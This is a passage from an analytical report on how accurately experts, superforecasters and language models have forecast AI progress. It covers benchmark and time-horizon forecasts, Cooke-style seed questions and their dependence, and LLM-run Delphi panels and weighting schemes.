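The specialists gave each of the four outcomes at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. This evidence probably favours the specialists by about as much as a single question would, between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but only if the outcomes were independent. One wave of progress in language models was behind all four, so anyone who foresaw it would have done well on every question.

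The specialists did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the hydrogen cost $7.50. The specialists expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million.

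In both areas, specialists expected more change than superforecasters. They were more accurate than superforecasters when change came quickly and less accurate when it came slowly, which may be why the groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, while members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. An organiser who picks specialists because they did better on AI benchmarks might only be picking people who expect a lot of change.

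The median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, a far bigger gain than any from choosing between groups. But the median did not beat a simple trend line, and the evidence that it beat a forecast of no change was weak. Individuals beat neither. The institute notes that these simple rules suited many of the questions, which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The AI benchmark scores did change, so a panel had more room to improve on the no-change forecast there.

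The organisers had also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run views to trust, but the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Because few of the 38 questions were about AI, this is weak evidence that no link exists. Still, nobody can yet cite the tournament in support of either side's view of AI risk.

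### Forecasts made since 2025

Results from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, suggest that forecasters had not learned enough from 2022, when few people outside the field had used a language model. In a survey from late November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard set of programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an OpenAI model scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

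This looks like a forecast for 2030 that came true five years early, but the score is noisy. One reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. The 95% interval for that score runs from about 12% to 62%. Before this result, the four best models had each solved one problem, and three different ones between them. The panel's figures were still clearly too low, because the question counts the best score on any of the sets.

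Another LEAP question was about METR's time horizon, which measures the length of software tasks an AI model can complete by how long they would take a human expert. In spring 2026, the longest tasks a model could complete 80% of the time took people 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR published a result of 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

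The same experts gave a 50% chance that models would reach eight-hour tasks by 2030. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes fewer than one and a half doublings, so their median implies one doubling about every three years. The measured figure had just doubled within the three weeks of the survey. A single model caused that jump, which is unlikely to recur every three weeks, but a doubling time of three years is hard to defend. The superforecasters' median of 2028 was somewhat easier to reconcile with the data.

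Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, scored a wider set of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress over the previous 18 months the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

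Todd chose which forecasts to score, and a different selection might have looked better, but he is open about his own errors. He forecast that by the end of 2026 models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, which was more than most of the panel expected. Models were at 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Part of his explanation is arithmetical. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Scores can't keep doubling, because they stop at 100%, but their odds can:

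odds = score/(100% − score)

If the odds double in each period, a benchmark score that starts at 2% rises to about 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40% and 57%. Someone who sees the rise from 2% to 4% and adds two points per period will expect 14% after six periods.

Forecasters who use odds still have to choose which trend to extend. Around the start of 2025, the best score on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to 24% with the announcement of o3, and by the end of the year it was 40.7%. Starting the trend at 24% would have produced a forecast of about 55% for September 2026, while starting it at 2% would have produced about 91%. The 91% forecast is close to what happened, but in December 2025 a careful analyst could easily have preferred the 55% forecast because o3 looked like a one-off jump.

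Forecasters have also done well on the same benchmark, FrontierMath. In a survey about progress in 2025, their median forecast for the end-of-year score was 40%, almost exactly right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found the median about right on one other benchmark, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on the fifth. Because these forecasts were for a fixed date, they could have been too high or too low, which makes them a fairer test than forecast dates that AI has already beaten. The 20-point miss was on Cybench, the set of hacking challenges that SaferAI used for its cyber panel and the only one of the five benchmarks that directly measures a dangerous capability.

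### Forecasters who expected faster progress

Other forecasts have overestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its figures with the first year's results. Although they were grading their own work, they found that progress had been only about 65% as fast as predicted, so a year of predicted progress took about a year and a half. They later raised the figure to 75%.

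Even this scenario was too slow on revenue. According to Todd, its largest AI company was earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual rate was about $65 billion.

The group's dates have since moved a lot. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 over about three months (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The forecasts hardly changed in August, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that they felt "somewhat more confident" because they had better models and more evidence.

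Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made their largest revision, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. In August, the chance of such a speedup by November had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model. All of the forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Previously, the most bullish forecaster had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

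METR's figure is itself an estimate, so this revision is not quite a forecast checked against an outcome. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up from 1.3-fold to threefold, and near the lower end of that range the August model would look much less wrong. The authors also published quickly and say the post may contain errors. Even so, the episode is a reason to be cautious about forecasters' confidence. Three forecasters who work on little else had improved their methods and become surer of their answer, then changed it by a year or more after one report.

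### Late on tests, early on practical help?

The two errors in biology suggest that experts expect AI to reach benchmark results later than it does and to give novices practical help sooner than it does. If this is true generally, a developer could adjust a panel's forecasts by moving the benchmark dates earlier and the dates for practical help later.

The evidence on benchmarks is fairly good. Experts predicted slower progress than occurred on the virology test, the tournament's AI questions, the programming problems and the recent mathematics scores, and within three weeks their forecast for the time horizon had nearly proved too slow as well. But these cases are not independent, because they all follow the same few years of progress in the same kind of model. If the errors on ten benchmarks have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much evidence as two independent cases. The survey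 on 2025 shows that a panel can also get most of its benchmarks about right, and *AI 2027* shows that some forecasters overestimate the pace of progress.

There is only one trial of practical uplift. On two other practical measures, both from Todd, outcomes exceeded the forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, and they had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

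Neither is a clean counterexample. Revenue and use reflect demand for AI, and the participants in the trial used AI a great deal without finishing more of the work. The figure for use at work also seems to come from the LEAP question whose form gave the past level as 2%, although a later version of the source implied about 4.1%. The panel expected use to double from 2%, but it actually grew by about 40% from 4.1%. The forecasters may have been too low on the level and too high on the growth, which would fit the rule.

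Experts may also overrate people, which would explain only part of both errors in biology. Experts who overrate virologists will expect AI to take longer to match them, and those who overrate novices will expect too many to succeed in a laboratory, with or without AI, as the virologists did most of all. But overrating people probably accounts for only a year or so of the delay on the virology test, and in the trial the forecasts were much further off for the group with AI than for the group without.

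Repeating the trial with current models would help to choose between these explanations. If about 7% of novices succeed with AI, as the forecasters now expect, practical uplift does lag far behind benchmark performance. If 25% succeed, the same forecasters will have greatly overestimated the success rate in 2025 and then greatly underestimated it in 2026. In that case, a developer who had moved the panel's dates later to correct for the first error would have made them less accurate.

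## Whether test questions can identify good AI forecasters

Moving all of a panel's dates to correct for a past error treats its members as equally mistaken. The alternative is to give more weight to the members who forecast AI best, and seed questions are meant to identify them.

### What an AI panel could use as seeds

A good seed question resembles the target question, has an answer that no panellist can know or look up, and resolves before anyone has to act on the forecast. Questions about AI that meet all three conditions are hard to find.

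| Possible seed | Relevance | Risk of leaks | Wait for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished benchmark scores | Good for benchmark dates, poor for uplift or harm | High, because laboratory staff may know them | Days or weeks |
| Events in the next few months, such as reported ransomware attacks | Depends on the event | Low if everyone answers at the same time | Months |
| Trial results not yet released | Good for uplift | Low outside the research team | Weeks, but trials are rare |

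Benchmark scores are the easiest material to get for test questions. But the people who know most about a model often work for the company that built it, and an employee who has already seen a score would earn a high weight for knowing it rather than for forecasting well. An organiser can avoid this by writing new problems and running a public model on them. Even then, an expert who knows today's models well may predict the score accurately and still have no insight into what models will do in three years.

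Questions about the next few months need a common deadline for answers. METR published its 3.1-hour time horizon while LEAP's survey was open, so anyone who answered afterwards could have looked it up. Questions about future events are also useful when language models are on the panel because, as Epoch AI points out, a model can't have learned answers in training that nobody knows yet. A standing panel could supply such questions regularly, and Sarma and colleagues suggest that asking the same experts repeatedly may show which of them respond best to new evidence. But weights based on a three-month question aren't available until the panel's other answers are three months old, so an organiser would do better to save the weights for the next meeting.

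The forecasts about the 2025 laboratory trial are the closest thing so far to a seed exercise on a dangerous capability. Parry and colleagues used the 12 questions that could be scored to identify the 15 most accurate of the 77 forecasters. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none was a virologist. If accuracy were unrelated to group, ten or more superforecasters would make the top 15 about 2% of the time.

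Giving all the weight to these 15 people would have changed the risk forecast very little. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all 77. The seed questions may well have identified the better forecasters of the trial, but those forecasters still disagreed widely about the outbreak. The middle half of their estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a more than 70-fold range.

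### When one surprise affects every answer

All 12 of those questions were about the same trial, so anyone who overrated the novices would have done badly on most of them. Seed questions about AI benchmarks have the same weakness, because one unexpectedly strong model can raise all the scores at once. Cooke's calibration score assumes that the outcomes of the seed questions are independent.

Suppose an expert gives quantiles for 20 benchmark scores, and a stronger model than almost anyone expected comes out before the scores do. No true scores fall below the expert's 5% quantile, 4 fall between the 5% quantile and the median, 11 fall between the median and the 95% quantile, and 5 fall above the 95% quantile. T is 14.0 and the calibration score is 0.003. The expert looks badly miscalibrated, but may have made only one mistake, which was not expecting such a strong model.

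Calleo measures the problem with a design effect, which is roughly how many times larger T will be on average, for a well-calibrated expert, than it would be with independent seeds. Dividing the number of seeds by the design effect gives the effective number, meaning how many independent seeds would supply the same evidence. When experts give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles and every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least ρ:

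design effect ≥ 1 + 0.271 × (N − 1) × ρ

effective number = N/(design effect)

N is the number of seeds, and the correlation is between the expert's errors on two seeds, after allowing for everything the expert knew. The factor of 0.271 arises because the score records only which of four bins each answer fell into, which hides some of the dependence between errors.

With 20 seeds and a correlation of at least 0.5, the design effect is at least 1 + 0.271 × 19 × 0.5, or about 3.6. The 20 seeds are then worth at most about 5.6 independent ones. If the correlation is exactly 0.5 for every pair, including the terms this bound omits lowers the figure to about 4.

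The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and nobody seems to have measured the actual value for AI benchmarks. If it is 0.25, the limit for 20 seeds rises to about 8.7. Writing more questions of the same kind helps little, because the effective number of seeds stays below 3.684/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand benchmark seeds would be equivalent to fewer than 7.4 independent ones.

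An analyst can correct the calibration score by dividing T by the design effect. For the expert with 20 benchmark seeds, T falls from 14.0 to 3.9 and the score rises from 0.003 to an unremarkable 0.27.

But an expert who always underestimates AI progress could have given the same answers. Calleo shows that one set of outcomes can't fully separate an expert's bias from a surprise nobody could have foreseen. Forecasters have underestimated benchmark scores for several years, so bias is a serious possibility, and it would be a mistake to apply a correction that treats it as an unforeseeable surprise. An organiser needs seed questions from several periods to tell the two apart.

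### Simulations and past panels

Calleo simulated perfectly calibrated experts and counted how many had calibration scores below 0.05. About 5% should score that low if the test questions are independent. Under the strongest dependence he tried, the share was 14% with 10 questions, 25% with 20 and 68% with 100. The share rose with more questions because the formula counted each one as new evidence, although most of that evidence was repetition. His corrected scores brought the share down to between 9% and 13%.

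No correction can recover information that the test questions don't contain. Calleo simulated experts whose intervals were about a third too narrow and tested them on 30 questions. Scoring corrected with the true correlations identified 65% of these experts when the questions were independent, but 34% when the design effect was about 2, meaning the 30 questions were about as informative as 15 independent ones.

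Surprisingly, in simulated panels of eight experts with 20 seed questions, the corrected weights did only about as well on new questions as the uncorrected weights, or slightly worse. The uncorrected scores are too low for every expert, but the error is largest for the bad ones. Dependence is therefore a stronger reason to distrust one expert's low score than to give up weighting.

The cut-off mattered more than the correction. When Calleo chose the cut-off in the usual way, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts, and the pool beat equal weights by 6% at best and sometimes did worse. When every expert kept a weight in proportion to their score, the pool beat equal weights by 14% to 19%. However, the simulated experts had the same faults on the new questions as on the seeds, which may not be true of experts on an AI panel.

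Calleo also recalculated the scores of 453 experts in 45 past studies. He had no measure of dependence for most of the studies, so he tested design effects of various sizes. Under the assumption of independence, 75% of the experts scored below 0.05, compared with 53% under a design effect of 2. A design effect of only 1.25 would move more than 5% of the weight among experts in 13 of the 45 studies. Even a design effect of 2 changed which expert had the most weight in only 4 studies.

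Calleo could estimate the dependence for three social science panels because their seed questions covered similar quantities in different regions and periods. One panel had estimated the number of terrorist attacks in each of eight regions in 2016.

| Panel | Seeds | Effective number, main estimate | Under other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence | 21 | 11 | 8 to 15 |
| Terrorism and conflict | 18 | 13 | 10 to 15 |
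| Oil and economic growth | 20 | 11 | 8 to 14 |

The correction did not fix the poor scores of any panel as a whole. All 15 experts on political violence scored below 0.001 before the correction, and only the best of them came close to 0.05 after it. It made more difference to individuals. One terrorism expert's score rose from 0.015 to 0.079, but only to 0.017 if the analyst assumed that seeds were related only by type of quantity. The data were not enough to show which assumption was right.

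### Choosing seeds with different causes

An organiser can avoid much of the problem by spreading the questions across different subjects. Suppose the 20 seeds come in five groups of four, on benchmark scores, ransomware reports, laboratory work by novices, sales of AI chips and the use of AI at work. If the correlation is 0.5 within each group and zero between groups, Calleo's formula gives a design effect of at least 1.4. The seeds are then equivalent to up to 14 independent ones instead of 5.6, without taking more of the experts' time. The true number of equivalent seeds would be lower, since faster AI progress could affect several groups together.

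Calleo advises analysts to record what each seed question has in common with the others, which takes no extra work if they do it while writing the questions. Cross-validation should also hold back whole groups of related questions. If an analyst sets the weights on ten benchmark scores and tests them on ten others from the same month, the experts who happened to be right about that month's new model will do well on both halves. Setting the weights on cyber questions and testing them on biology questions would be a much harder test, and closer to what the panel needs.

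### Whether a good score carries over

Results on AI suggest that some weights would fail such a test. In the 2022 tournament, specialists forecast the AI benchmark results better than superforecasters did. But superforecasters did better than virologists and biosecurity experts at forecasting the result of the laboratory trial.

An analyst who had weighted specialists and superforecasters by the average probability they gave to the tournament's AI outcomes, about 25% and 10%, would have given the specialists 72% of the weight. Applying these weights to the virologists' and superforecasters' forecasts for novices with AI, 40% and 16%, would have produced a forecast of 33%. Equal weights would have produced 28%, and the true figure was 5%. Weights based on the trial's results would have erred the other way, by favouring superforecasters, who by Todd's count have recently underestimated AI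 progress more than AI experts have.

The evidence for the reversal is only four related benchmark questions and one trial. The specialists were also different people with different training. Nobody seems to have tested the same forecasters on both kinds of question.

The reversal may also reflect the experts' outlook rather than their skill, because people who expect a lot of change do well whenever results are high. A better set of seed questions would mix subjects where forecasters have tended to guess too low, such as benchmarks, with subjects where they have tended to guess too high, such as hands-on work by novices. Doing well on both would be better evidence that an expert's forecasts deserve weight.

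Accuracy in the tournament was almost unrelated to estimates of catastrophic risk, so weighting people by accuracy would have barely changed the group's risk estimates. Accurate people may still be better at judging long-run risk, but we can't tell from these results because nobody knows the right answers.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use them to test whether accuracy over the first few years predicts accuracy over eight years. One of these questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

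### Tests on language models

A language model can answer hundreds of test questions for a few dollars, so it is much easier to test than a busy virologist. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) used language models for every role in a Delphi study. Five simulated experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, gave estimates with reasons. Another model summarised these, and the simulated experts answered again. Repeating the ransomware study that SaferAI ran with nine people took one model 11 minutes and cost $11.

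To check accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI system's score on a hacking benchmark and asked the simulated experts to estimate it from the other systems' scores. On three benchmarks, the estimates from two leading models correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. They were off by about 5 percentage points on average, while guessing the mean of the other scores was off by 12 to 20.

When Lorenz and Fritz asked for Cybench scores without showing any others, the errors were about three to four times as large, so the models were not just remembering the scores. Yet the task was mostly to place a system between others of known strength. One simulated expert put GPT-4o at about 30% because it was weaker than a system that scored 60% and stronger than one that scored 22.5%. A forecaster of future AI has no stronger system to compare the target with. On CyberGym, one of the three benchmarks,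 the estimates were furthest off when the hidden system had beaten every system that the simulated experts could see. These checks also used only one round of answers, so they don't test whether the Delphi feedback helps.

The simulated experts also gave a range for each score. These ranges contained the true score between 39% and 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz had not asked for a particular level of confidence, but anyone who treated the ranges as 90% intervals would be far too confident.

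The models' estimates were sometimes close to people's. In SaferAI's pilot, one model's estimates differed from group A's by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 17. The models and people diverged most on open-ended numbers and distant dates. For the most capable AI in the ransomware study, the human median for the number of attackers was 30, one model's was 27 and the other's was 175. In a repeat of a study of melting ice sheets, both models expected about half as much sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming as human experts did. These comparisons don't show who was right, and two panels can agree because they have read the same reports.

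The feedback also produced a clear case of herding. The form for the ransomware study gave a typical ransom of $550,000 and a 30% chance that the victim pays. The question was meant to be about ransoms that victims had paid, but four of one model's five simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000. The fifth interpreted the question correctly and answered $575,000, then cut its answer to $275,000 after the feedback showed that the others were much lower. The other model also had one expert who disagreed with the rest, but that expert kept its answer and explained why.

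Giving a model different roles adds little variety. When one model played different roles, its answers differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, and by only 0.5 after the feedback. When different models played the same role, their answers differed by 4.8 points, and by 4.4 after the feedback. Five roles played by one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five, so an organiser who wants several opinions should use several models.

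### Weighting the models

If the models differ, seeds might show which to trust. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, tested this on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. They call their weights "Cooke-style", but the formula is different:

weight ∝ exp(average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave the correct answer on each seed, and the average is over the seeds in one subject. The weight is therefore the geometric mean of those probabilities. A model with a mean of 0.8 gets twice the weight of a model with a mean of 0.4. Weights vary far more under Cooke's own formula, which can easily give one expert a thousand times the weight of another.

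The weights made little difference in a panel of three strong models. In a mixed panel of seven, they raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 83.8% with equal weights to 87.8%. The best model alone scored 88.0%, so an analyst could have done as well by using the seed questions to choose one model.

Zheng and Zhang also compared setting weights separately for each subject with using a single set for all subjects. With 50 seeds per subject, separate weights were slightly more accurate on MMLU-Pro (87.4% against 86.8%). With five seeds per subject, they were slightly less accurate (85.9% against 86.5%). Separate weights helped more when they added artificial experts that were confidently wrong about economics and usually reliable elsewhere, raising accuracy on economics from 84.7% to 88.9%. Members of an AI panel may well likewise be good at cyber questions and poor at biology, but 20 seeds in all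 are too few for an organiser to measure this reliably for each subject.

Exam questions have known answers, and the models may have been trained on some of them, so forecasting tournaments are a better test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on general questions about the future. The superforecasters had last answered in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI has caught up on traditional questions and thinks researchers now need to learn how quickly its accuracy falls on other kinds.

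The best evidence that past scores can identify good forecasters comes from a tournament run by the forecasting website Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares AI forecasting programs with a team of ten professional human forecasters. The ten best programs, combined into a team, scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, which is practically a tie. A team of all 274 programs scored 12.08 points below them, which on a yes-or-no question is equivalent to giving about 11% less probability to what happened.

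Metaculus chooses the ten programs by their results on questions that the professionals don't answer, so the selection was tested on new questions. But it used about 200 seed questions in the spring round, many more than a panel of busy experts would answer. Both sets of questions also cover the same mixture of subjects, from elections to company results, and resolve within months. A program selected this way has shown that it can forecast more questions of that kind, which is weak evidence that it can forecast a date several years away.
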